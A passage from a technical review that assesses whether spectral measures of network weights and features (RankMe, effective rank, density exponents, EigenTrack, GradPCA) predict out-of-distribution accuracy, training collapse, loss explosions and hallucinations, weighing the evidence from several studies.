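This seems to contradict Chou and colleagues, who found that networks with lower-dimensional classes transfer worse. But they measured dimension on the classes the networks had learned, whereas the 260-model comparison measured it on images from the dataset the new readout would be used on. Intrinsic dimension can be low there because the network gathers images of each new class into tight clusters, which would help the readout. Chou and colleagues also compared small networks of a single design with similar accuracy, while the 260-model comparison included many designs and training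 methods.

### Architecture, training objective and width

RankMe predicted accuracy much better within each of four architecture families than across all models pooled, with significant positive correlations in 23 of 24 combinations of family and dataset. But these correlations may partly reflect model size, because RankMe tends to rise with width (the number of features), and wider models in a family are often bigger and better. The results change when RankMe is divided by width.

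| Architecture | RankMe, CIFAR-100 | RankMe/width, CIFAR-100 | RankMe, EuroSAT | RankMe/width, EuroSAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXT | 0.82 | 0.27 | 0.78 | −0.39 |
| RegNet | 0.90 | −0.54 | 0.80 | −0.83 |
| ResNet | 0.84 | −0.42 | 0.55 | −0.77 |
| Vision transformer | 0.60 | 0.11 | 0.61 | −0.39 |

Across all 24 combinations, RankMe divided by width had a significant positive correlation in only one and a significant negative correlation in eight. Much of RankMe's success within families may therefore come from width, which is known without processing any images. Dividing by width is a crude correction, though. When the spectrum decays as a power law, RankMe grows more slowly than width, so the division penalizes wide models even if their spectra have the same shape. A partial correlation that holds width fixed would be fairer.

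The training objective also matters. For the 32 self-supervised models, stable rank had a significant positive correlation on all six datasets, from 0.37 to 0.89. For the 209 models trained with labels, the correlation was significant on only three datasets and was negative on EuroSAT. Arputharaj and colleagues explain that many self-supervised methods explicitly push features to spread out, while ordinary classification training does not. RankMe showed almost the opposite pattern, with significant correlations on five datasets for the models trained with labels and on only two for the self-supervised ones. Even intrinsic dimension had no significant correlation for ResNets on four of the six datasets.

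The study did not run the residual test, because it made no adjustment for in-distribution accuracy. It trained a new readout on every dataset and adjusted only intrinsic dimension for model size. Researchers could use the same models to test whether any of these measures predicts accuracy on flowers or satellite images once ImageNet accuracy is known. ImageNet accuracy would be a demanding baseline, given what Wenzel and colleagues found about it.

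### The condition number and the solver

The condition number is the largest singular value of the feature matrix divided by the smallest non-zero one. In the pooled results it seemed as good as RankMe, and on EuroSAT it was the best measure in the table. But the readout came from the formula

W = (XᵀX + λI)⁻¹XᵀY,

where X holds the features, Y the labels and λ is a small ridge penalty. Without the penalty, this amounts to dividing the labels' component along each axis by the corresponding singular value. The condition number therefore directly affects how sensitive the readout is to small errors, whatever information the features contain.

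Arputharaj and colleagues checked this by replacing the readout with a nearest-neighbour rule, which gives each test image the label of the most similar training image without inverting a matrix. The condition number's correlation fell from 0.33 to 0.04 on CIFAR-100, from 0.27 to 0.02 on food and from 0.37 to 0.04 on scenes. It fell to 0.33 on EuroSAT, where it remained significant. They conclude that most of its apparent success came from the solver. The positive sign is still puzzling, because a large condition number should make a least-squares readout worse. Intrinsic dimension had similar correlations with both readouts. Stable rank's correlation on CIFAR-100 doubled to 0.50 with the nearest-neighbour rule. A study that used only one kind of readout could easily have ranked these measures differently.

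### 108 small language models

In *Disentangling Geometry, Performance, and Training in Language Models*, Kulkarni, Springer and colleagues (2026) ran an experiment on language models with more control over training. They trained 108 models with 4 to 75 million parameters (excluding embeddings) on 8 to 128 billion tokens, varying batch size, weight decay and learning rate. They focused on the unembedding matrix, which turns the final features into a score for every token in the vocabulary. They measured this matrix's effective rank, which is the entropy-based count over its singular values divided by the count's maximum.

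Models with a higher effective rank generally had lower loss, with large exceptions. Among the 28-million-parameter models with a loss near 5, effective rank ranged from about 40% to 80% of the maximum. The team measured loss on programming code to test behaviour under shift. Loss on code rose almost linearly with in-distribution loss and had no consistent relation to effective rank. The table gives the rank correlations of loss on code with the effective rank of the unembedding matrix and with that of the final features.

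| Adjustment | Unembedding matrix | Final features |
|---|---|---|
| None | −0.67 | 0.83 |
| Model size and tokens, linear fit | −0.04 | 0.00 |
| Model size and tokens, scaling law | −0.69 | 0.80 |
| All training settings | −0.13 | 0.12 |

In the first row, both measures have strong correlations, with opposite signs, but a simple linear adjustment for model size and amount of training data removes them. The adjustment in the third row, which uses a standard formula for how loss falls with size and data, barely changes the original correlations, which suggests that the formula fitted these unusually varied models badly. After an adjustment for all training settings, neither correlation is significant, and adding either measure to a baseline of size, compute and tokens did not improve predictions on held-out models.

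These adjustments do not include in-distribution loss, so this is not the residual test either. But the two losses lie close to a line, which leaves little for a spectrum to explain. The training settings also account for much of the original correlation. As batch size grew, effective rank rose steadily, while loss first fell and then rose. Kulkarni and colleagues conclude that effective rank mainly reflects how a model was trained, and recommend comparing it only between models with matched settings.

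The results were more favourable to spectra when the team compressed the models by storing their weights at lower precision. Some of the smallest models with very low effective rank performed much worse after compression, although they had performed well before, so the spectrum distinguished models that ordinary loss did not. The correlation between effective rank and loss after compression stayed significant, though weak, when the team adjusted for all training settings (−0.21 on familiar text and −0.22 on code). However, compression changes the weights rather than the data, so this is evidence about a different kind of fragility from out-of-distribution failure.

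### 499 open language models

Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) report much more impressive predictions in *Spectral Signatures of Large Language Models*. They estimated the density exponent of every main weight matrix in 499 open models from the upper half of each matrix's eigenvalues. Each transformer block has seven such matrices, so a model's signature is seven lists of exponents, each ordered by depth. They measured the similarity of two models as the average rank correlation between matching lists. To predict a model's benchmark scores, they averaged the scores of the three models most similar to it, giving more weight to the more similar ones.

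In 100 trials with random halves of the collection, the average error was 1.95 points on MMLU, a test of general knowledge on which the models scored between 23 and 71. The average error on three other benchmarks was between 2.3 and 3.3 points. An alternative method that runs each model on a set of prompts did worse on two benchmarks and better on two, and took about eight times as long to process a model.

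The method may be identifying families of models more than measuring quality. In a separate experiment, the signature correctly matched 126 of 128 models to their base models. Fine-tuning barely changes the signature, so fine-tuned versions of Llama-2 remain close to one another. A random split puts some of them in the reference half and others in the test half, and a test model's nearest neighbours are then likely to come from its own family. Models in the same family often have similar scores, so the method could predict well by copying those scores.

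The definition of similarity supports this interpretation, because a rank correlation uses only the order of the exponents across layers. If every exponent in a model rose by 5, its similarity to every other model and its predicted scores would stay the same, although the model would be much worse according to heavy-tailed self-regularization. The accurate predictions are therefore not evidence that smaller exponents mean better models. Adding random noise as large as the typical variation in a model's weights also left its similarity to the original model at about 0.98. Noise that strong would probably ruin the model's answers, yet the method would predict nearly the same scores.

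Zhang and colleagues examined variation within two Llama families, using fine-tuned models that had gained more than five points over their base. They report a significant rank correlation between predicted and true scores in seven of eight cases, which suggests that the signature captures more than which base model was used. But the table appears to list p-values and not correlations, so it doesn't show how strong the relation is. Fine-tuned models also form smaller families, and in the same study models derived from CodeLlama clustered separately from other descendants of Llama-2. A clearer test would leave out whole families at a time, or check whether the signature predicts scores better than each base model's average does. Recognizing families is useful in its own right to an evaluator who suspects that a supplier has misstated a model's origin.

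### Estimates from unlabelled shifted data

Other methods often predict out-of-distribution accuracy well, but they use unlabelled examples of the shifted data. *Confidence and Dispersity as Signals* (2025), a paper on evaluating and ranking models without labels, cites work on three common approaches.

The simplest method uses a confidence threshold. Suppose a network classifies 90% of familiar images correctly. The developer sets the threshold so that the network's confidence exceeds it on 90% of those images, then measures the share of foggy images that also exceed it. If 70% do, the estimated accuracy in fog is 70%.

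To measure agreement, the developer needs at least two networks and checks how often pairs of them give the same answer on familiar and on shifted images. When accuracy on the line holds, agreement follows nearly the same line, so the developer can fit the line without labels and use it to estimate accuracy on the shifted data from in-distribution accuracy. *ODP-Bench* (2025), a benchmark for such methods, reports a rank correlation between an agreement-based score and true performance of 0.93 on ImageNet-R (artistic renditions of ImageNet classes) and 0.98 on RxRx1 (microscope images of cells). The original theory behind agreement assumed well-calibrated models, yet calibration was much worse on RxRx1, where the method did better, so the theory evidently doesn't fully explain why the method works.

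The nuclear norm is also a spectral measure, but it is computed from the network's outputs. The developer stacks the predicted class probabilities for all the images into a matrix and adds up its singular values. For four images and two classes, the sum is about 2.83 if the network is certain every time and chooses each class twice. It is 2 if the network is certain but always chooses the same class, and about 1.41 if it gives each class a probability of 50% every time. A high value indicates confident predictions spread across the classes, which tends to accompany high accuracy when the true classes are balanced.

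All three estimate accuracy on data that have already arrived, which is easier than forecasting because the shift's effect on the network's outputs can be measured. A weight spectrum, or a feature spectrum computed from familiar images, has to predict failure under shifts that nobody has seen, so it would be unfair to reject it for being less accurate than agreement. That defense is weaker for α-ReQ and RankMe when researchers compute them from the new dataset's images, as in the 260-model comparison. They do have one advantage there when the classes are new, because the feature spectrum is still available but the existing readout gives no usable predictions to compare or threshold.

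Estimating accuracy from unlabelled data also has limits. If a spurious cue reverses, two networks that rely on it can confidently agree on the wrong answer. *Accuracy on the Curve* (2023) found that agreement matched accuracy almost perfectly without spurious correlations but exceeded it when they were present, so an estimate based on agreement would be too optimistic when a warning matters most.

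## Whether the alarm comes before the damage during training

Supporters of heavy-tailed self-regularization (HT-SR) make the best-known claim that damage during training can show up in a spectrum before it shows up in held-out loss or accuracy. They studied small networks trained for an unusually long time.

### Grokking and the late collapse

In grokking, a network soon fits its training examples perfectly but does badly on test examples. Much later, its test accuracy suddenly rises. Prakash and Martin (2025), in *Grokking and Generalization Collapse*, kept training after that rise. Their network had three layers, with 200 units in each hidden layer, and learned from 1,000 MNIST digits. They multiplied its starting weights by eight, used no weight decay and trained for 10 million steps. Test accuracy peaked at about 1 million steps and then fell to about 50%, while training accuracy stayed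 perfect. This late fall, which they call anti-grokking, is an in-distribution failure.

| Density exponent | Before grokking (100,000 steps) | Peak test accuracy (1 million steps) | After the collapse (10 million steps) |
|---|---|---|---|
| First layer | 5.0 | 3.6 | 0.9 |
| Second layer | 2.9 | 2.3 | 1.3 |
| Average | 4.0 | 2.9 | 1.1 |

Both before grokking and after the collapse, the network fits its training data but does badly on the test data. The exponent clearly distinguishes the two stages. After the collapse, the exponent is below 2, where *SETOL* predicts overfitting.

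Four rival measures did not clearly mark the collapse. The total size of the weights and the share of inactive units both kept growing throughout. The entropy of the weights fell sharply during the collapse, but earlier research had linked such a fall to good generalization. The fourth measure, how much the outputs change when a tenth of the weights are set to zero, stayed low. However, *Late-Stage Generalization Collapse in Grokking*, a 2026 follow-up by the same two researchers, includes a run with a different weight scale in which the size of the weights, a much simpler measure, also registered the collapse. It averaged 17.5 before grokking, 16.8 around the peak and 27.6 during the collapse.

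The follow-up relies mainly on another signal, which it calls correlation traps. WeightWatcher randomly shuffles the entries of a weight matrix, which destroys any pattern among them, and recomputes the spectrum. The new spectrum should follow the Marchenko-Pastur law. A trap is an eigenvalue far above the law's upper limit. It must come from the sizes of the weights, since their arrangement is now random.

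One huge weight is enough to cause a trap. If a matrix with N rows contains a weight of size w, the column holding it has a squared length of at least w². The largest eigenvalue of WᵀW/N is then at least w²/N, wherever the shuffle puts the weight. For a square matrix whose other weights have variance σ², the upper limit is 4σ², so any weight larger than 2σ√N pushes the largest eigenvalue above it. In the 200 × 200 second layer, that threshold is about 28 standard deviations from zero. A developer could look for such weights without computing a spectrum.

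After the collapse, the first layer had 7.5 traps on average and the second had one. The first layer's strongest direction, drawn as an image, looked like a figure 8. The conclusion in the follow-up is that the layer had memorized particular training digits.

The two papers disagree about whether the exponent gives any warning. Prakash and Martin write in 2025 that its fall below 2 "directly precedes and coincides with" the fall in test accuracy. The 2026 paper reports that the exponent falls below 2 just after accuracy drops, and that the number of traps rises as accuracy falls. Neither paper gives a lead time in steps. At peak accuracy the average exponent was still 2.9, so an alarm set at 2 would not yet have gone off. The best hint of a lead is a single trap in a plot labelled "right before collapse". The 2025 paper also lists one trap in each layer at peak accuracy, but its text says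 there were none before the collapse, and the 2026 paper's table agrees with the text.

The same experiments suggest that false alarms would be a problem. With a little weight decay, test accuracy dipped slightly and then stayed near its peak, yet two traps appeared in the first layer and one in the second. An alarm triggered by any trap would have gone off in this run.

The exponent did worse on a second task, in which a small transformer learned to add numbers modulo 113. Test accuracy averaged 97% around the peak and 68% afterwards. (The follow-up's abstract describes both collapses as a return to chance, but chance is 10% for digits and below 1% here.) The average exponent rose from 2.02 to 3.89, whereas on MNIST it had fallen. Four of the eight weight matrices had exponents below 2 at the peak, and none did after the collapse. An alarm triggered by exponents below 2 would therefore have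 gone off at the peak and stopped after the collapse. The trap count did better. No matrix had any traps before the collapse, and each had between three and seven after it.

The follow-up also reports unusually many layers with exponents below 2 in gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b, two open models from OpenAI, and suggests that this may harm the models in unpredictable ways. It does not measure any harm, and in the addition task, exponents below 2 appeared alongside excellent test accuracy.

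### Rank in healthy language models

A spectral alarm needs a range of values that counts as healthy, but the feature spectra of language models change a great deal in ordinary training. In *Tracing the Representation Geometry of Language Models from Pretraining to Post-training*, Li, Agrawal and colleagues (2025) analysed checkpoints (saved versions) of models from two open families, OLMo-2 and Pythia, with up to 12 billion parameters. They passed about 15,000 web texts through each checkpoint and computed the spectrum of the last layer's features for the final token. Their RankMe measure is the effective rank, because it uses covariance eigenvalues.

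Loss fell almost steadily during pretraining, but the effective rank dropped sharply during learning-rate warmup, then grew two- to threefold, and then shrank again. The decay exponent moved in the opposite direction. During the growth phase, the models' predictions increasingly matched the frequencies of short word sequences in the training data. Most of the improvement on TriviaQA, a set of factual questions, came in the final phase, while rank was falling.

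An alarm set for falling rank would have gone off while the models were learning to answer questions. Across the checkpoints of six models, the correlation between effective rank and accuracy on a set of science questions ranged from −0.62 to −0.89. Both quantities change with training time, so these correlations don't show that a lower rank improves the answers. But they contradict the simple rule that a higher rank means a healthier model.

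The direction also depends on the kind of training that follows. Li and colleagues tracked the 8-billion-parameter model Tülu 3.1 through three stages. Effective rank rose and the decay exponent fell during supervised fine-tuning, in which a model imitates example answers, and preference training, in which it learns to favour the better of two answers. Reinforcement learning on problems with checkable solutions had the reverse effect. After this stage, the model solved more competition mathematics problems when allowed 16 attempts at each, but fewer when allowed 256. Li and colleagues interpret this as a loss of variety in the model's solutions.

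The paper's abstract says that fine-tuning and preference training reduce out-of-distribution robustness, but the experiment behind this claim is narrower. The researchers fine-tuned OLMo-2-1B checkpoints from different points in pretraining on Anthropic-HH, a collection of conversations with an assistant. With longer pretraining, loss on held-out Anthropic-HH conversations fell, while loss on conversations from another collection, AlpacaFarm, levelled off or rose slightly. The researchers also fine-tuned the same checkpoints on AlpacaFarm and had a language model judge the two versions' answers. As pretraining went on, the win rate of the Anthropic-HH version fell from 14% to 9%, and the effective rank of the original checkpoints rose.

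This result links rank to robustness only through the length of pretraining, which also changes many other things about a model. The falling win rate could also mean that the AlpacaFarm versions improved. The experiment did not include preference training, and Li and colleagues describe their findings as mainly correlational. They do not propose a rank at which a developer should stop.

Kulkarni and colleagues fine-tuned OLMo models on Python code and found that the effective rank of the unembedding matrix did not reliably predict how well the models learned the code or how much they forgot. The models with the most collapsed matrices tended to perform best even after fine-tuning. This result does not refute the other study, because a weight matrix can behave differently from the features, but it gives developers little reason to treat low rank as a warning sign.

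### A test against held-out loss

Wang tested spectral alarms more strictly than anyone else discussed here, using Qwen3-0.6B. The first experiment fine-tuned the model for 1,000 steps on Dolly, a collection of instructions and answers, and measured loss and spectra on 256 held-out Dolly texts. Some runs trained on just eight examples, repeated throughout. These runs ended with an average loss of 4.43, 75% higher than the 2.53 in healthy runs. Their effective rank was 329, compared with 175 in healthy runs.

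An alarm set for falling rank would not have gone off, and a developer who picked the model with the highest rank would have picked one of the worst. The variance had spread out, with the largest eigenvalue falling from 85 to 75 while the total variance rose from 650 to 820, so the leading direction's share dropped from 13% to 9%. A learning rate 15 times too high also damaged the model, but it lowered RankMe when the features were centred, so neither a rise nor a fall in rank alone could serve as the warning for both kinds of damage.

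Wang therefore built a monitor that detects changes in either direction, and tested it on runs in which the damage began at a known moment. For each of three random seeds, a model trained normally for 300 steps. Four copies then trained for 600 more steps, with measurements every 10 steps. One copy continued as before, one trained at a higher learning rate, one trained on the eight repeated examples, and one trained on school mathematics problems from GSM8K at eight times the normal learning rate. Because the copies shared the same history, any later difference came from the new training conditions.

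The monitor tracks five statistics, including centred RankMe and effective rank. For each one it keeps a running sum,

S_t = max(0, S_{t−1} + z_t − 0.5),

where z_t is the statistic's distance above its healthy average, in healthy standard deviations. A second sum uses −z_t to detect a fall. If a statistic stays two standard deviations above average, the first sum grows by 1.5 at every measurement, whereas small fluctuations in both directions tend to cancel out. The alarm goes off when any of the ten sums passes its threshold.

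The healthy averages and thresholds for each seed came only from the healthy runs of the other two seeds, so the seed's own healthy run was a fair test for false alarms. The competing alarm went off when held-out loss rose more than three standard deviations above its healthy average. The table gives the number of steps from the split to each alarm.

| Alarm | High learning rate | Repeated examples | Mathematics | Healthy runs |
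|---|---|---|---|---|
| Held-out loss | 10 | 20–30 | 10 | No alarms |
| All five statistics, both directions | 10–20 | 20–30 | 20–60 | 60, 450 and 460 |
| Falling centred RankMe only | 10–20 | Never | 20–30 in two of three runs | 530 in one run |

The two-sided monitor detected all nine damaged runs, but it went off before the loss alarm in only one, by a single 10-step interval. It went off at the same time as the loss alarm in two runs and later in six, by as much as 50 steps. It also went off in all three healthy runs, where the loss alarm never did.

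Healthy runs set off false alarms because they differed from one another more than each one fluctuated. For example, centred RankMe was about 814.2 for one seed and about 813 for the other two, while the standard deviation within runs was 0.5. Wang later measured each statistic's change since the split, which removes constant differences between runs. One healthy run then set off no alarm, but the other two still did, after 140 and 240 steps, and the monitor no longer went off before the loss alarm in any damaged run.

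Watching many statistics makes a false alarm more likely. If each of ten independent tests had a 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one would be about 40%. Limiting each test to a 0.5% chance guarantees a total of at most 5%, even if the tests are not independent. Two healthy runs cannot show that a test meets this limit, because the observed rate can only be 0%, 50% or 100%. It would take about 600 healthy runs without a false alarm to show, with 95% confidence, that one test's rate is below 0.5%.

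The loss alarm was so fast partly because it averaged over about 31,000 tokens, which left very little noise. Wang had set a rise of 0.30 above the healthy copy's loss as the minimum for serious damage, and the mathematics runs took between 190 and 220 steps to reach it. The spectral alarm came at least 130 steps earlier, which could have given a developer time to intervene, but the loss alarm would have given more.

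The mathematics runs also show that an alarm is not enough to decide what to do next. The alarm detected a rise in loss on Dolly from 2.58 to 2.98, but the model was also learning what it was supposed to learn, with loss on GSM8K falling from 1.40 to 1.10. In the other two kinds of damaged run, GSM8K loss rose to between 2.2 and 3.0, so the harm extended to text quite unlike the training data. The study measured lead time only against loss on Dolly, which leaves open whether a spectrum could give earlier warning of harm on unfamiliar text.

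Wang concludes that the spectrum is better for diagnosis than for early warning, because the direction of change helps identify the kind of damage. However, the direction depends on when the developer measures it. In two of the three mathematics runs, centred RankMe triggered the alarm for a falling value within 30 steps, but in all three it ended above its value at the split.

These results come from one small model, three seeds and one fixed set of held-out texts. The evidence for the main reversal, in which rank rose as the model got worse, comes from one kind of damage. All the damage began abruptly. The spectrum might be more likely to give early warning in a larger model that deteriorates slowly, or it might produce more false alarms as healthy runs drift.

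### Massive activations and centring

Some spectral readings suggest a problem when the model has none. In the middle layers of many transformers, a few features take values far larger than the rest. Researchers call these values massive activations. Because of them, the middle layer of the unmodified Qwen3-0.6B has an effective rank of only 1.06, with 99.5% of its variance along one direction.

The effective rank would be 1.03 if the remaining 0.5% lay along a single other direction, and 1.07 if it were spread evenly over all 1,023 others. So unless the dominant share changes, the effective rank would barely change, however much the other directions did.

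Rescaling every token's feature vector to the same length fixes this in the middle layer but barely changes the last layer, because the model already applies a similar rescaling there. The last layer's effective rank is 193 before and 192 after. A developer who runs the same code on several layers could therefore get sensible values from one and meaningless values from another.

Subtracting the average feature vector (centring) can reverse the direction of the signal. With the high learning rate, centred RankMe fell by 4.7, 6.7 and 16.4 in the three runs after the split. The original, uncentred version rose by 14.4 and 10.5 in the first two and fell by 1.5 in the third. Two developers monitoring the same run could therefore see opposite trends in what their software calls "RankMe", and Wang notes that implementations rarely report whether they centre the features.

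### Longer leads, fewer healthy runs

Papers on other monitors report much longer warning times, but from weaker tests. The most impressive figures come from Qiu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Spectral Alignment as Predictor of Loss Explosion in Neural Network Training*. In a loss explosion, the loss suddenly shoots up during training and the run may be ruined.

Qiu and colleagues compute the cosine of the angle between each input vector to a layer and the direction that the layer's weight matrix amplifies most, its top singular vector. In a healthy layer, some cosines in a batch are positive and others negative. If nearly all have the same sign, the layer pushes nearly every input the same way. Qiu and colleagues argue, with an approximate proof for simple ReLU networks, that training then increases the largest singular value, and activations and gradients grow with it until the loss explodes.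 This problem can't be detected from eigenvalues alone, because it depends on how the weights and the features line up.

In a GPT-2 model trained with low-precision arithmetic, the average cosine had dropped below −0.2 by step 6,671. The largest singular value looked abnormal from about step 8,000, and the loss exploded at about step 11,000. In Qwen2.5-0.5B with a high learning rate, the average cosine was about −0.2 by step 76, and the loss exploded at about step 647. Stable rank was much less useful because it was about 9 in both the stable and the unstable GPT-2 runs, and in the failing Qwen run it dropped only just before the explosion.

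A warning thousands of steps ahead would be valuable, but each experiment compares only one failing run with one stable run. The researchers had first used abnormal singular values to find the layers where the trouble started, so they already knew where to look. They also set no alarm threshold in advance, so the results do not give a false-alarm rate. The two Qwen runs had different learning rates, which may partly explain the early difference between them. The method looks promising for preventing wasted training runs, but a model can lose accuracy on new data without its loss exploding during training.

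*Monitoring Neural Training with Topology* (Kalinowski, 2026) proposes a Collapse Index based on the shape of the feature cloud. The index links each feature vector to its nearest neighbours, then tracks the connected pieces, loops and hollows that form and how easily small movements would destroy them. Kalinowski compared it with IsoScore, a spectral measure of how evenly variance is spread across the eigenvalues, while fine-tuning three small language models to judge sentence similarity. On average, the Collapse Index reacted 1.4 epochs (passes through the training data) before IsoScore.

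Kalinowski reported that the index led task performance by about 3 to 6 epochs, but the method used would give a positive lead even if the index had no predictive value. Kalinowski shifted the index against performance by various numbers of epochs, considered only shifts in which the index came first, and took the one with the strongest correlation. For bert-base, one of the three models, the average lead was about 3 epochs, but the correlations had the wrong sign, with a high index tending to come before better performance. Shifting the index improved the correlation in only 52% of that model's configurations. The study gives no alarm threshold and no false-alarm rate on held-out healthy runs, and Wang makes a similar criticism.

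*Feature Lottery?* (2026) sets a threshold for a ratio computed from a network's hidden features without labels. In one degrading run, the ratio crossed the threshold at epoch 2, while accuracy did not change by 5% until epoch 10. But when the researchers changed the batch size from 256 to 32, the ratio also moved by about the threshold amount at epoch 2, and performance later improved. The ratio therefore showed that the run was different, but not whether it was worse. The study leaves a proper comparison of detections and false alarms across several seeds to future work.

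How often developers measure a network during training can matter as much as what they measure. *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See* (2026) studies networks that are trained to resist a simple adversarial attack and suddenly lose their resistance to stronger ones. Warning statistics computed once per epoch went off in only 3 of 11 failing runs. The researchers measured two runs at every batch and found a clear build-up in both. The variance of one tracked quantity rose at least 150-fold over the last 3,000 batches before the failure, and some individual examples failed 100 or more batches before the network as a whole did. A spectrum computed only at occasional checkpoints could easily miss a build-up this short.

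All these alarms were tested on familiar data or on the training process itself. *Prospective Prediction of OOD Degradation from Source-Side Training Dynamics* (2026) addresses distribution shift more directly. It uses only measurements on the training distribution, up to the current step, to predict whether a lasting fall in out-of-distribution performance is approaching. In convolutional networks, its predictor could distinguish periods shortly before such a fall from periods long before it, while a predictor based only on training time could not. Much of the signal remained when training loss and training accuracy were excluded.

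The full predictor worked poorly on a plain fully connected network, but statistics of the network's outputs kept much of their predictive value. This favours outputs over internal measurements for an alarm that has to work on more than one architecture. How far the alarm precedes the damage also depends on the study's definition of damage, a fall of more than 0.05 in its performance measure. A developer would need earlier runs with known out-of-distribution failures to calibrate such a predictor for a new architecture.

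## What spectral alarms can do in a safety evaluation

A spectral number is useful to a safety evaluator only if it could change a decision about whether to release a model, stop an update or distrust a single answer. Qiu and colleagues' warning of loss explosions could justify stopping a training run, but mainly to save computing time, because nobody is likely to release a model whose loss has exploded. The greater safety concern is an update that finishes normally but leaves a model that behaves badly on untested inputs.

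### Tracking the spectrum of a single answer

A feature spectrum describes a set of inputs, so it normally cannot flag a single input. But a language model produces a feature vector for every token it writes, so one answer supplies enough vectors for a spectrum. *EigenTrack* (Ettori, Darabi and colleagues, 2025) uses this to detect unfamiliar inputs and hallucinations, which are fluent but false answers.

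1. At each token, join the feature vectors of several layers into one long vector.
2. Stack the vectors for the last N tokens into a matrix. This window slides forward as the model writes.
3. Compute the matrix's singular values σ and convert them to covariance eigenvalues, λ = σ²/N.
4. Reduce the spectrum to 22 numbers, including the largest eigenvalues, the gaps between them, the entropy and two measures of distance from the Marchenko-Pastur law.
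5. Feed these numbers, window by window, to a small recurrent classifier. This is a network that keeps a memory of earlier steps, and it outputs a score for failure.

Under the Marchenko-Pastur law, noise of variance 1 in a window of 50 tokens with 20,000 features each would produce 50 non-zero eigenvalues, all between about 361 and 441. Ettori and colleagues expect a hallucinating model's features to lose structure and their spectrum to drift towards this one. They argue that the law is a suitable baseline because features are only weakly correlated with one another. That is doubtful in layers with massive activations. But the classifier learns from labelled examples, so the detector can work even if the law describes healthy features poorly.

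To test it on unfamiliar inputs, the team used everyday questions from WebQuestions as in-distribution data and legal questions from Eurlex as out-of-distribution data. The table gives the AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen unfamiliar input scores higher than a randomly chosen familiar one (0.5 is chance).

| Detector | LLaMa-1B | LLaMa-3B | LLaMa-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| EigenTrack | 0.855 | 0.892 | 0.924 |
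| ODIN (adjusted output confidence) | 0.801 | 0.842 | 0.921 |
| Energy score (from all output scores) | 0.832 | 0.852 | 0.890 |
| Highest output probability | 0.701 | 0.710 | 0.720 |
| Cosine distance | 0.819 | 0.877 | 0.920 |

EigenTrack comes first each time, but its lead over ODIN shrinks from 0.054 on the smallest model to 0.003 on the largest. It also had the major advantage of training on labelled examples of both kinds of question, while the other detectors saw no unfamiliar examples. Ettori and colleagues call the comparison fair because AUROC doesn't depend on a threshold, but that doesn't remove the advantage. Their classifier may simply have learned to recognize legal language. An evaluator who doesn't know what kind of unfamiliar input will arrive can't collect examples of it for training.

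The detector's AUROC for hallucinations was between 0.82 and 0.94 across seven models. The team gave each model a passage with either its matching question or an unrelated one, and labelled answers to the unrelated questions as hallucinated, using another language model to check consistency. The detector may therefore have learned to recognize a question that doesn't fit its passage. Detection improved sharply within the first few tokens, which the team presents as early warning. But the mismatch is in the prompt before the model writes anything, so the improvement doesn't show that the spectrum changes before an error.

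Better labels can greatly reduce the apparent success of such detectors. *The Illusion of Progress* (2025) tested several on three question-answering datasets. Earlier work had often judged an answer by how many words it shared with a reference answer. The paper instead used a language model's judgements of correctness, which agreed much better with human judgements, and the average scores of two spectral detectors fell.

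| Detector | Llama, word overlap | Llama, judged | Mistral, word overlap | Mistral, judged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Effective rank | 0.765 | 0.638 | 0.765 | 0.611 |
| EigenScore | 0.763 | 0.686 | 0.817 | 0.656 |
| Perplexity | 0.715 | 0.725 | 0.737 | 0.570 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.751 | 0.760 | 0.782 | 0.712 |

EigenScore uses eigenvalues to measure how consistent several sampled answers are, and semantic entropy measures how much they differ in meaning. With the better labels, semantic entropy beat both spectral detectors on both models. Answer length alone could rival the more complex methods, so a spectral detector is worth installing only if it outperforms answer length.

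### Looking for directions that familiar data leave empty

An evaluator without examples of failure can model familiar data and flag inputs that don't fit. *GradPCA* (Seleznova, Chou and colleagues, 2025) does this with gradients. An input's gradient lists how much the network's output would change if each parameter changed slightly. In a well-trained classifier, inputs of the same class have similar gradients, so the gradients of familiar data lie close to a subspace with about as many dimensions as there are classes. GradPCA averages the gradients of each class, finds the subspace these averages span, and flags a new input if too small a share of its gradient's squared length lies inside. For example, if the gradient is (3, 4) and the subspace is the first axis, that share is 9/25, or 0.36. The method needs class labels for the familiar data.

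Seleznova and colleagues also explain when spectral detection should work, for gradients or any other feature vector h(x). If familiar data have no component along some direction, an input that does have one must be out-of-distribution, provided h is continuous at that input. Detection is possible only if such a direction exists and other inputs can have a component along it. If familiar data span the whole space, the share of h(x) inside their span is always 1, so the detector never flags anything.

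Real covariance matrices are estimates, which weakens the guarantee. Suppose the true matrix has C non-zero eigenvalues, the smallest of which is λ_C, and the estimate is off by at most ε. An input is then certain to be out-of-distribution if its share inside the estimated subspace is below

1 − 2ε/(λ_C − ε).

This threshold is 0.78 if ε is a tenth of λ_C, but it is zero if ε is a third of λ_C, and the theorem then guarantees nothing. Eigenvalues are therefore useful for checking whether this kind of detector can work, but the detector itself needs the eigenvectors. The theory also fits Harun and colleagues' finding that neural collapse helps detect unfamiliar inputs, since collapsed features leave most directions empty.

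The experiments compared networks pretrained on a large, general image collection with networks trained only on the dataset in question. The table shows average AUROC in percent.

| Detector | CIFAR-100, pretrained | CIFAR-100, not pretrained | ImageNet, pretrained | ImageNet, not pretrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GradPCA | 94.0 | 86.0 | 82.1 | 90.2 |
| DICE | 93.2 | 82.8 | 70.6 | 91.7 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 90.7 | 83.7 | 74.7 | 43.6 |
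| GAIA-Z | 64.0 | 88.6 | 68.7 | 72.7 |
| Highest output probability | 82.1 | 82.1 | 61.7 | 71.5 |

GradPCA was first or second in each column and always beat output confidence. The Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far out a feature vector lies relative to the usual variance along each axis, did worse than chance on one ImageNet network. Seleznova and colleagues conclude that methods based on the geometry of familiar data suit pretrained features, while methods that look for abnormal behaviour, such as low confidence, suit networks without pretraining. This explains the methods' rankings better than it explains their scores, because GradPCA scored better on the ImageNet network without general pretraining.

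### Unusual inputs and wrong answers

Detecting unusual inputs and predicting errors are different tasks. *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* (2016) treated them as related problems and used output probability for both. Suppose a network misclassifies 45 of 900 familiar images and 30 of 100 unusual ones. A perfect detector of unusual images would flag only the 100 unusual ones, including 70 that the network classified correctly, and would miss 45 of the 75 errors.

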